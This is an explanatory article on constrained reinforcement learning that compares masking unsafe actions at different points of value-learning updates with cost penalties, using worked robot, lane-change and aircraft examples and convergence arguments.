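# Masking unsafe transitions versus penalties in value learning for constrained reinforcement learning

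## Value learning, safety constraints and the places a mask can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions collect the most reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or overheating, within a limit. Many methods in both fields rely on value learning, in which the agent estimates how much future reward follows each action in each situation and picks actions with high estimates.

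Such an agent can easily learn to favour unsafe actions, because a forbidden shortcut often does lead to more reward. Designers can prevent this in two broad ways: by subtracting a penalty from the reward for unsafe behaviour, or by using a mask, also known as a safety gate. A mask returns 1 for a safe combination of state and action and 0 for an unsafe one, which determines which combinations may influence the value estimates. Masking is less simple than it looks, because a value-learning algorithm can apply the mask in several places, and the choice of place changes the values it learns.

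### How an agent learns the value of an action

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

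The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. With these values for the best policy, an agent could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state. In practice, it has to estimate them. It could wait for each episode to end and average the returns, but those vary a lot between episodes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate after every step, moving it towards a TD target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. As Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the TD target varies less than a full return but is biased whenever the estimate at the next state is wrong.

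Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, uses the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum runs over all next actions a′ and α is a learning rate. Suppose a warehouse robot rolls forward one step, earns a reward of 1 and arrives at a junction. There it can cut across a loading bay where people work, an action with a current estimate of 10, or go round, with an estimate of 6. The estimate for rolling forward is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the TD error is 10 − 4 = 6, and the estimate rises from 4 to 7. The robot did not enter the loading bay on this step, yet the value of entering it is now part of the value of the step before. Further updates carry it back to every state that leads to the junction.

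Taking the maximum over actions is easy when the robot has two routes to choose from, but hard when it can choose any steering angle in a continuous range. Actor-critic methods therefore train both a policy, called the actor, and a function that estimates the values of the actor's choices, called the critic. The critic's target uses an average over the actor's next actions instead of the maximum. If the robot's actor picks each route with probability one half, the next value is 8, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and the estimate rises from 4 to 6.1. When the critic is a neural network, training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, usually the squared TD error over a batch of steps.

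### Budgets and limits at every step

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c to each step, separate from the reward, and a limit l:

maximise E( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) subject to E( Σ γᵗ cₜ ) ≤ l

This is a budget constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach the next charging station without running out of battery. The car may use a lot of energy on one hill if it saves some elsewhere. More worryingly, because the formula limits the expected cost, a policy can also offset a high-cost journey with low-cost ones. If 99 journeys out of 100 have zero cost and the last has a cost of 100, the average is 1, and the policy satisfies a limit of 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, including a stricter one in which the total cost of a trajectory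 must stay within the budget with probability one.

A state-wise constraint has to hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats it as a special type of constrained process in which each transition must satisfy a hard cost limit. Collision avoidance is an example, because avoiding crashes earlier should not permit a robot to crash later. *FISAR* (2020) describes how to rewrite a per-step constraint as a cumulative one by giving each violation a cost of 1 and summing over a finite horizon without discounting. The two constraints are equivalent if the limit is zero, because the expected number of violations can be zero only if violations have probability zero. They are not equivalent for any positive limit, which allows violations with some probability.

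An agent can obey a state-wise rule now and still be unable to obey it later. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but no action will prevent the crash. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy starting there can satisfy the constraint at every later step. A gate that checks only the immediate cost will let the car enter infeasible states and will block actions only after the crash has become unavoidable.

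To look further ahead, an agent can learn a second critic. The reward critic Q_r estimates discounted future reward, and the cost critic Q_c estimates discounted future cost. Both use the same kind of target, which for Q_c is c plus γ times the cost estimate at the next state. Suppose the loading bay carries an expected future cost of 2 and the way round carries none. If the actor picks between them with equal probability, the cost target for rolling forward is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This sum suits a cost budget. For state-wise safety, Keswani and colleagues instead learn a hazard critic, which approximates the worst violation still to come under the safest continuation, so many harmless steps don't obscure a severe one.

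### Charging for cost

A penalty method replaces the reward by r − λc and solves the resulting unconstrained problem.

With a fixed λ, the designer sets the penalty per unit of cost once and accepts whatever total cost results. A Lagrangian method learns λ instead. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses a typical rule. After each episode, it adds to λ a small multiple of the episode's cost minus the limit, and it never lets λ fall below zero. For example, if λ is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the limit is 5, an episode with a cost of 8 raises λ to 1.3, and a following episode with a cost of 3 lowers it to 1.1. Each update is a gradient step on the multiplier in the Lagrangian form of the constrained problem. Bista warns that the policy may keep violating the constraint while λ is still adapting.

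If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the penalised reward under any given policy equals Q_r − λQ_c, because of the linearity that Wachi and colleagues point out. At the junction, the robot compares 10 − 2λ for the loading bay with 6 for the way round, so it goes round when λ exceeds 2 and cuts across when λ is smaller. A designer can train one critic on the combined reward, or train separate critics for reward and cost and combine them only when choosing an action. Girstl and colleagues note that a single critic is slow to adapt to a large change in λ, because the whole function has to change. Separate critics avoid this, but each has to learn the dynamics of the same environment.

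Whether a penalty is the right tool depends on the constraint. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study problems in which an action is either valid or invalid, and a single attempt reveals which. They describe penalties for invalid actions as a form of Lagrangian relaxation and call the approach "fundamentally flawed" for learning, because it mixes a deterministic yes-or-no signal with a noisy reward. This argument is good when the state and action alone determine whether the action is allowed, but much weaker for a budget, where the same action can be acceptable early in an episode and ruinous later.

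### Where the training data come from

An online agent acts, observes and learns in a loop. Many online algorithms store the state, action, reward, cost and next state from each step in a replay buffer, then sample these records at random for further updates. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can reuse old records because they can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's own behaviour.

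An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, which often includes unsafe episodes, and never acts during training. The main problem is out-of-distribution actions, which are next actions that the maximum or the actor selects although the dataset contains nothing like them in that state. The network still estimates values for these actions, and selecting for high values tends to favor overestimates. An online agent would discover the error by trying the action, but offline the error remains and bootstrapping spreads it to other estimates. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe. They push the cost estimates of those actions above the limit, so that a single test against the limit excludes both unfamiliar and unsafe actions.

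### Four places for a gate

Every gate needs a test that returns 0 or 1, and the tests differ in how far ahead they look. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) compares a constraint signal for each action with a threshold. Xu and colleagues apply a budget to single actions by checking whether Q_c, the cost still to come, is at most the whole limit l. This check ignores cost already incurred. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the system to verify that a safe continuation exists after the action. This test may block safe actions (a false-unsafe error), but it never allows unsafe ones (a false-safe error) if the model covers everything the real system can do. Learned tests can make both errors.

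Given such a test, one generic update has room for it in four places:

choose a in state s, observe r and s′, then

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · w(s, a) · ( r + γ · max over a′ in B(s′) of m(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Ordinary Q-learning does not restrict a, includes every action in B(s′), and sets m and w to 1. An actor-critic method replaces the maximum with an average under the policy.

1. The executed action. A gate here changes what the agent does and which experience it gathers, but leaves the formula for the target alone. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) writes it as a shield that sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest, with a default action for states where nothing passes.

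2. The maximum in the target. A restricted maximum lets B(s′) contain only safe actions, so the algorithm learns the values of an agent that will stay within them. It amounts to ordinary Q-learning in a process without the unsafe actions, and it converges under the usual conditions if every state has a safe action left. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) has an applied case, where the target takes the best feasible option out of 27 discrete actions.

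3. The next value. A zeroed target keeps unsafe actions in the calculation but multiplies their values by m = 0, which makes it an algorithm about what an unsafe action is worth, not about whether it is available. Xu and colleagues do this to the reward critic, averaging over the actor's choices. The masked process that Reboul and colleagues define has the same effect on the values of safe actions: an invalid action there earns nothing and sends the agent to an absorbing state with no further reward.

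4. The training loss. A dropped transition has w = 0, so the algorithm learns nothing from that step and keeps whatever estimate it had. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), an agent that learns about safety stops receiving observations once the system enters the unsafe region, while a second agent that learns the task carries on. The gap in the first agent's data is real enough that the method adds a separate supervised loss to fix the value of unsafe states.

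All four are called masking, and published methods often combine them. Krasowski and colleagues use "action masking" for a deep Q-network to mean restricting both the executed action and the maximum in the target. Without the second restriction, the agent values a step by the return it could get from actions that the mask blocks. Kalweit and colleagues show with a small counterexample that masking only when extracting the policy can miss the best safe policy.

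A mask can also apply to the actor alone. Keswani and colleagues train their critics on the whole dataset and drop transitions only from the actor's loss, including those where the state looks feasible but the recorded action looks unsafe. *Replay For Safety* (2021) uses a softer alternative to dropping transitions, adjusting the probability of replaying each stored step.

When a gate on the executed action overrides the policy's command, the designer must choose whether to record the action the policy proposed or the one the system carried out. Bista wants the critic to learn from the executed action, since that action produced the outcome. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms may store either. The disagreement is partly about what the value means. An agent that stores proposals learns what happens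 when it proposes an action and the filter responds, which is useful as long as the filter stays on.

The warehouse robot example shows how much the results of the four gates can differ after one update. The actor again picks each route with probability one half, and the gate rejects the loading bay. In the row for the executed action, the target still averages over the actor's unmasked choices. In the last row, the gate has rejected the recorded step itself, for instance because a filter overrode the robot's command.

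| Place of the gate | Next value | TD target | New estimate (old: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 8 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Executed action only | 8 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Restricted average | 6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Zeroed target | 3 | 3.7 | 3.85 |
| Dropped transition | none | none | 4 |

The restricted average rescales the remaining probability, so the way round gets full weight, while the zeroed target leaves half of the probability on an action with a value of zero. If Q-learning's maximum replaced the average, both targets would be 6.4, because the larger of 6 and 0 is 6. This agreement depends on the safe action having a positive value.

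## Taking the maximum only over safe next actions

Constrained Q-learning, which Kalweit and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the clearest example of a restricted maximum. It uses the same set of safe actions to compute the training target and to choose what the agent does.

### The update and its counterexample

The designer supplies one or more constraint signals. Each signal c_k assigns a number to an action in a state, and each has a threshold β_k. The safe set of a state contains the actions that stay within every threshold:

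B(s) = { a : c_k(s, a) ≤ β_k for every k }

For a car on a motorway, one signal might be 1 when a planner predicts that a lane change is dangerous and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of zero.

During training, the algorithm draws a recorded step (s, a, r, s′), works out the safe set of the next state, and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

When the car drives, it finds the safe actions in its current state and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

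The recorded action a does not have to be safe. If the data contain a dangerous lane change, the algorithm learns a value for it too. This does no harm if the values are stored in a table, because neither the target nor the driving rule uses that value. But in a neural network, the value estimates for different actions share weights, so errors in the unsafe values can still distort the safe ones.

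Some earlier lane-changing systems trained with ordinary Q-learning and applied the mask only at execution. Kalweit and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example. An agent reaches a fork. The lower branch leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper branch leads to a second fork, where one action passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting.

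Ordinary Q-learning passes the 3 back to the first fork, so going up looks better than going down. A mask applied only at execution cannot correct this, because going up is itself safe. The mask acts only at the second fork, where it removes the path worth 3 and leaves the agent with 1. If the update also uses the mask, the 3 never reaches the first fork and the agent goes down.

| Method | Value of going up | Value of going down | Reward collected |
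|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | 2 | 3, by the unsafe path |
| Mask at execution only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask in the update and at execution | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The loss from masking only at execution has no upper limit. If the safe exit from the upper branch gave a reward of −100 instead of 1, the agent would still go up, because its estimate for the second fork would still be 3. Masking only at execution causes no loss if the best unrestricted policy is already safe.

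### What the restricted update converges to

Let T_B be the operator that replaces every estimate with its expected restricted target:

(T_B Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, and every safe set is fixed and non-empty. Then T_B is a contraction, so applying it to any two tables of estimates reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give essentially the following proof in *GUARDIAN*.

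Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between them over all states and actions. In any next state s′, let a₁ be the safe action with the highest value under Q₁. Then

max over B(s′) of Q₁ = Q₁(s′, a₁) ≤ Q₂(s′, a₁) + d ≤ max over B(s′) of Q₂ + d

Swapping the tables gives the reverse inequality, so the two maxima differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, the rewards cancel, and discounting multiplies it by γ. The updated tables therefore differ by at most γd.

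The proof uses both conditions on the safe sets. If B(s′) were empty, there would be no a₁ to pick. If the safe set depended on the estimates, the maxima of Q₁ and Q₂ could be taken over different sets, so they could differ greatly even if the two tables were almost identical.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated updates converge to a single table Q_B from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps through the table cut the error by a factor of 100. Q-learning uses sampled steps instead of full sweeps, and it converges to the same table if the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every pair. To learn just the safe pairs' values, the agent only has to keep trying those pairs, because their values don't depend on the values of unsafe pairs. It can therefore learn the values it needs without taking an unsafe action.

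On safe state-action pairs, Q_B equals the optimal value function of the decision process with every unsafe action removed, because both satisfy the same equation and that equation has only one solution. On an unsafe pair, Q_B is the value of taking the unsafe action once and behaving safely and optimally from then on.

The restricted maximum introduces no bias if the goal is to solve the problem without the unsafe actions. Its values can never exceed the unrestricted optimum Q*, because a maximum over fewer actions cannot be larger. Any gap comes from excluding those actions, not from estimation error. Let δ be the largest difference, across all states, between the highest Q* over all actions and the highest Q* over safe ones. Subtracting the two fixed-point equations shows that the largest gap is at most γ(δ + the largest gap), and hence at most γδ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the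 rule can lower a value by up to 9.

The restriction does not cure overestimation in offline training, because a safe action can be missing from the dataset too.

### Safe sets that depend on the policy

Some rules don't define a fixed safe set. Kalweit and colleagues want their car to make at most two lane changes in ten seconds, and whether a lane change now will break this rule depends on what the car does next. They therefore learn to predict the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, H. The one-step prediction is the immediate cost. The h-step prediction is the immediate cost plus the prediction for h − 1 steps from the next state, assuming the car takes its currently preferred safe action there. An action is safe if its H-step prediction is within the limit.

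The safe set and the policy now depend on each other, so the contraction proof no longer applies. Kalweit and colleagues instead offer a theorem about policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's values and switching to the highest-valued action in each state. According to the theorem, policy iteration converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints if each switch considers only actions in the current policy's safe set.

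The proof has a gap. Its first inequality bounds the value of the current policy above by the value of the best action in that policy's safe set. This holds if the current policy's action is in that set, but the procedure only guarantees that the action was in the previous policy's safe set.

The theorem fails in a two-step example. A car chooses twice whether to change lanes or keep its lane, and then the episode ends. The first lane change earns a reward of 5, the second earns 1, and keeping the lane earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The constraint allows at most one lane change over the two steps, and the initial policy keeps its lane both times.

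Under the initial policy, a lane change at the first step looks safe because the car will keep its lane afterwards. A change at the second step also looks safe because nothing follows it. The procedure adopts both changes at once, and the new policy breaks the limit. In the next round, a change at the first step is unsafe because the current policy will follow it with another. The car therefore gives up the change worth 5 and keeps the one worth 1.

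| Policy | First step | Second step | Lane changes | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | keep | keep | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | change | change | 2 | 5.9 |
| After two rounds, and from then on | keep | change | 1 | 0.9 |
| Best policy within the limit | change | keep | 1 | 5 |

Starting from the best policy does not help, because the first round adds the second lane change and the same sequence follows. So the theorem is false for limits of this kind. It holds when the constraints concern only the current action and the first policy is safe in every state. The safe set then stays the same in every round, and the procedure is ordinary policy iteration with the unsafe actions removed.

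The contraction proof does not apply in the example because the second state does not record whether the car has already changed lanes. If the state includes this fact, the limit depends only on the current state and action, and the proof applies again.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, take this approach for a broad class of rules. They write each rule as a finite automaton, a machine that tracks the relevant history and enters a failure state when the agent breaks the rule. They then add the automaton's current state to the state of the environment, which makes the learning problem larger. In the Atari game Seaquest, one of their rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton has more than 30 states.

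### When no action is safe

If B(s′) is empty, the restricted maximum is undefined. Setting it to minus infinity would be logical, since no action should lead to such a state, but a neural network cannot be trained on an infinite target.

Kalweit and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that staying in the lane is always safe in their driving task. When constraints conflict, the safety rule takes priority. The assumption is reasonable in their simulator, where a separate controller manages speed and the distance to the car ahead. On a real road, a lorry might brake so suddenly that staying in the lane is the most dangerous option, but the update would still treat it as safe.

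With a model of the system, a designer can instead remove dead ends before learning starts. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this for a simulated aircraft. The method divides combinations of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into roughly 10,000 cells. The available actions in each cell are 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. Hard limits apply to aerodynamic pressure, load, heating and Mach number.

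The algorithm deletes every cell that has no admissible action, meaning one that respects the hard limits and leads to a remaining cell. Deleting a cell can leave others without an admissible action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. Every remaining cell then has at least one admissible action, and the Q-learning target takes its maximum over the admissible actions of the next cell. If the model were exact, an aircraft that obeyed the mask would never leave the remaining cells.

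This construction has two weaknesses. First, the algorithm tests each cell at a single representative point, and an aircraft elsewhere in the cell may end up somewhere different. Second, the controller is biased toward actions close to its previous command, to avoid jerky flight, while the target takes the maximum over all admissible actions. Rastgoftar argues that the values should reflect all feasible decisions, but the controller can't switch freely between them, so the values are too optimistic for it. This is a milder form of the mismatch in the fork example.

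The main result is one simulated flight. The vehicle starts with a flight-path angle outside a designated safety box, returns to the box and settles near its cruise condition of 35 km and 2,500 m/s without breaking a hard limit. The flight isn't compared with a baseline, so it shows that the method can work but not how much the masked target contributes.

A third option is a backup policy. Goodall and Belardinelli train one policy to collect reward and another to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Before each step, the agent estimates this probability for the proposed action, assuming that the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the estimate is below the allowance for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses. The combined policy keeps the total probability of breaking the rule within ε if the backup policy alone would keep it below ε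 from the start, the allowances add up to at most ε, and the risk estimates are correct.

The reward values use a zeroed target instead of a restricted maximum. When a check rejects a proposed action, the agent also updates that action's value towards zero, so that it stops proposing the action. If all rewards are non-negative, the two targets give the same values for safe actions, as they did with a maximum in the warehouse example. A state with no safe action gets a value of zero, although the backup policy might still collect some reward there.

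Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence under this non-negativity condition. One of their test environments, MediaStreaming, has negative returns, so the theorem does not cover it unless the rewards are first shifted upwards. The optimality result also holds only relative to the chosen allowances. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that dividing ε equally between the steps, though simple, is usually too cautious.

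With known dynamics, the method earned higher returns than ProbShield, another method with formal guarantees, in all four environments used to compare them, including 26.3 versus 19.0 in one grid world. A correct Bellman update can still give poor results if the safe set is wrong, and the method's safety was much less reliable when it had to learn the risks from experience. In MiniPacman, where the required probability of staying safe was 0.99, the model-free version achieved only 0.894. The version that learned a model reached 0.984, but its return was 0.063, compared with 0.912 for the model-free version.

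### Averages and soft masks

Cai and colleagues use an actor-critic method with a restricted average, which rescales the actor's probabilities over the safe actions:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ over safe actions b of π(b | s), for every safe action a

The critic's target then uses the average value under π_safe. For a fixed policy, this update is also a contraction, because averaging, like taking a maximum, cannot magnify the difference between two value tables. Its fixed point is the value of that policy. Whether that value approaches the safe optimum depends on how well the actor improves the policy. Cai and colleagues prove convergence for the version with a maximum, not for the average that their algorithm uses.

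The target also differs from the behaviour, because a filter called the guardian replaces each unsafe action the actor proposes with the *nearest* safe action instead of sampling from π_safe. Suppose a car can steer by 0, 1 or 2 degrees, the actor chooses these with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and 2 degrees is unsafe. The estimated values of 0 and 1 degrees are 10 and 4. Rescaling gives each of them a probability of one half, so the next value in the target is 7. But the guardian changes every proposal of 2 degrees to 1 degree, so the car steers by 1 degree 80% of the time, and the average value of its actual actions is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2.

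The actor's loss has no mask either. It pushes the actor towards any action with a high estimate, including unsafe actions that the agent never executes online. The agent therefore still needs the guardian after training to act safely.

Cai and colleagues report a mean normalised score of 3.02 on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps of experience per game. This is 45% above earlier methods that combine offline and online data. Their system also changes how it samples and mixes the data, so the score does not show how much the masked target contributed.

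Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, replace the yes-or-no mask with weights. They start from a behaviour policy that should only visit safe states, such as a hand-written controller with some added randomness, and use it to collect all the data. The agent then has no experience of unsafe actions and could easily overestimate them. To counter this, the target favours actions that the behaviour policy is likely to take:

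r + γ · τ · ln( Σ over a′ of p(a′ | s′) · exp( Q(s′, a′) / τ ) )

Here p is the behaviour policy mixed with a small share η of uniformly random choice. The term after γ is the highest value that any policy can achieve at s′ after subtracting τ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, which measures how far it departs from p. Without the random share, this divergence would be infinite for any policy that might take an action the behaviour policy never takes.

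Because of the random share η, every unsafe action keeps some weight. In the warehouse example, the unsafe loading bay has an estimate of 10 and the way round has 6. Suppose the behaviour policy always goes round and η is 0.1, so the loading bay has a weight of 0.05 and the way round has 0.95. A hard mask gives a next value of 6. The soft mask gives 6.33 with τ = 4, 7.30 with τ = 1 and 9.70 with τ = 0.1. As τ falls, the target approaches the ordinary maximum and the mask stops working.

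A large τ has the opposite drawback of also penalising safe departures from the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes the best safe action only 10% of the time, always taking that action incurs a penalty of about 2.3τ. Lim and colleagues prove that their update has a unique fixed point, but for these reasons the fixed point is generally not the optimal value of the problem with unsafe actions removed.

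The leak matters less when values are stored in a table, because an action the agent never tries keeps its initial value. In FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, the values of unsafe actions stayed at zero throughout training. Lim and colleagues found that their method learned faster there than ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policy, and varied less between runs.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lim and colleagues treated any angle above 9 degrees as unsafe. Among policies with the maximum return of 500, theirs had the smallest average peak angle in every setting. However, their method performed poorly overall in the two most restricted settings with continuous forces, which they attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

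## Setting the value of unsafe next actions to zero

A restricted maximum needs at least one safe action in every state and, with continuous actions, a way to search only among the safe ones. A zeroed target has neither requirement, because the actor proposes next actions as usual and the gate multiplies the value of each unsafe one by zero. However, the agent then values unsafe actions at zero, and whether that is low depends on the rewards.

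The main example is Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which Xu and colleagues designed for offline training under a cost budget l.

### CPQ's three steps

The first step trains the cost critic with an extra term in its loss:

minimise E( (Q_c(s, a) − target)² ) − α · E( Q_c(s, b) )

The first average is over recorded steps, and the second is over recorded states, each paired with an unfamiliar action b from a distribution ν. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss raises the cost estimates of unfamiliar actions. To find such actions, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs it. The codes of recorded actions stay close to a standard normal distribution. CPQ then samples several actions from the actor and counts an action as unfamiliar if its code is too far from that distribution.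 The weight α is also learned, and stops rising once the average cost estimate of the unfamiliar actions reaches 1.5 l.

This step deliberately distorts the cost critic, and the distortion can spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues found that a Lagrangian actor update worked poorly with the distorted critic. They therefore use the critic only to test whether an estimate is above l, so how far above l it lies matters less.

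The second step trains the reward critic towards the target

r + γ · E( m(s′, a′) · Q_r(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from the actor

where m is 1 if Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l and 0 otherwise. CPQ keeps two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, to counter overestimation. It keeps only one cost critic, because the lower of two cost estimates would tend to understate the danger.

In the third step, the actor maximises the average of m(s, a) · Q_r(s, a) over its own actions in the recorded states. The second gate, m(s, a), is needed because the first gate applies only to next actions. If the dataset contains an unsafe action with a large immediate reward, Q_r still includes that reward, and an actor trained on Q_r alone would choose that action.

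### An absorbing state with no reward

For a fixed policy π and a fixed mask m, the zeroed update converges to a single table Q̂ that satisfies

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Σ π(a′ | s′) · m(s′, a′) · Q̂(s′, a′)

The update is a contraction for the same reason the restricted average is, although the weights π · m may now sum to less than 1. If the gate rejects every action in a state, the weights sum to 0 and the equation is still well defined.

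The masked process of Reboul and colleagues, in which an invalid action earns nothing and leads to an absorbing state that pays nothing, shows which problem this table solves. They define it for a finite horizon, but the same construction works with discounting. The action values Q_m of the masked process satisfy

Q_m(s, a) = m(s, a) · ( r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q_m(s′, a′) )

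Multiplying both sides of the equation for Q̂ by m(s, a) gives this equation, with m · Q̂ in place of Q_m. The solution is unique, so Q_m = m · Q̂. Q_m and Q̂ are equal on safe pairs. On an unsafe pair, Q_m is zero, while Q̂ is the value of taking the unsafe action once without being stopped. CPQ's third step multiplies by m again, so its actor chooses according to Q_m. In effect, the actor learns as if any unsafe action ended the episode before the actor received the action's reward.

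Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) used the same update earlier, in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, to exclude state-action pairs that are too rare in the dataset. They set the value of these pairs to zero and prove that the result is the value of a modified policy. Whenever the original policy would choose an excluded pair, the modified policy instead takes an extra action that leads to a zero-reward absorbing state. Their rarity test can reject a common action in a rare state, whereas CPQ's familiarity test measures only how unusual the action is given the state.

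CPQ's mask changes with the actor, because Q_c describes the current actor. CPQ could therefore have the same problem as policy iteration in the lane-change example, which reached the wrong answer because its safe set depended on the policy.

### Zero is pessimistic only if rewards are non-negative

Xu et al. call zero a "pessimistic estimate". This is correct in their formal setting, where every reward lies between 0 and some upper bound, so no value can be negative. Reboul et al. and Liu et al. make equivalent assumptions.

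Without the assumption, the gate can make the agent prefer an unsafe state. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe region and earn r per step forever, or earn r once by leaving for a state where the gate rejects every action, which gives that state a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r and leaving is worth r + 0.9 × 0 = r, so leaving is worth more when r is negative.

| Reward per step | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Higher value |
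|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 1 | staying |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | leaving |

CPQ's cost test can let the agent leave for a state where every action fails the test. Suppose the cost limit l is 10, leaving has no immediate cost, and every action in the next state has an expected cost of 11. The test rejects all of those actions, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected cost of leaving is only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so the test allows it.

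With negative rewards, the problem arises even without such a dead end. In CPQ's third step, every unsafe action in the current state scores 0 and every safe action scores less than 0, so the actor learns to choose the unsafe ones. A target that uses a maximum fails similarly, because one masked action raises a state's value to zero if all the safe values are negative. Negative rewards are common, for example when a designer penalizes a robot for using time or energy.

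The same problem occurs when episodes end early, because learning libraries generally set the value after the end to zero. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) added constants to the rewards of several tasks so that the rewards were always positive or always negative. When balancing two linked poles on a cart, an actor-critic algorithm achieved an average return over 12 runs of 8,662 with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative rewards. Kobayashi's alternative, which deliberately underestimates the value after the end, achieved 9,358 and 8,132 respectively.

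However, positive rewards don't always help. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, the same algorithm, with the value after the episode's end set to zero, did worse with positive rewards (−15.2) than with negative ones (−6.3). Kobayashi notes that undervaluing the end of an episode can also discourage an agent from ending it by succeeding. A safety gate would cause the equivalent problem if it made a false-unsafe error and rejected the action that completes the task.

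A benchmark can hide the bias if all its rewards have the same sign. For this reason, *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes two versions of a three-state problem. In both, the agent can continue until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward is +1 per step in the first version and −1 in the second, so an algorithm biased toward ending early does badly on the first and well on the second.

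### Choosing a floor

The remedy is to give masked actions a value f that is low enough. From a feasible state, an agent that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward r_min at every step, so its value is at least

r_min + γ · r_min + γ² · r_min + … = r_min / (1 − γ)

If f is at or below this floor, a masked action never looks better than a safe one. In the example with a reward of −1, the floor is −10. With f = −10, leaving is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, the same as staying, and any lower f makes staying better.

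Subtracting r_min from every reward and keeping the value of unsafe next actions at zero has the same effect, because it raises all safe values by −r_min / (1 − γ) relative to the absorbing state. Several methods for walking robots rely on non-negative rewards. *CaT* (2024) cuts off an agent's future reward with a probability that grows with the size of a constraint violation. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues assume non-negative rewards there, noting that this loses no generality if rewards have a lower bound. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same mechanism, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and then sets any negative total to zero. Clipping is cruder than shifting because it removes the differences between rewards that were below −0.5 before the bonus. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the main task reward is a product of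 terms between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative.

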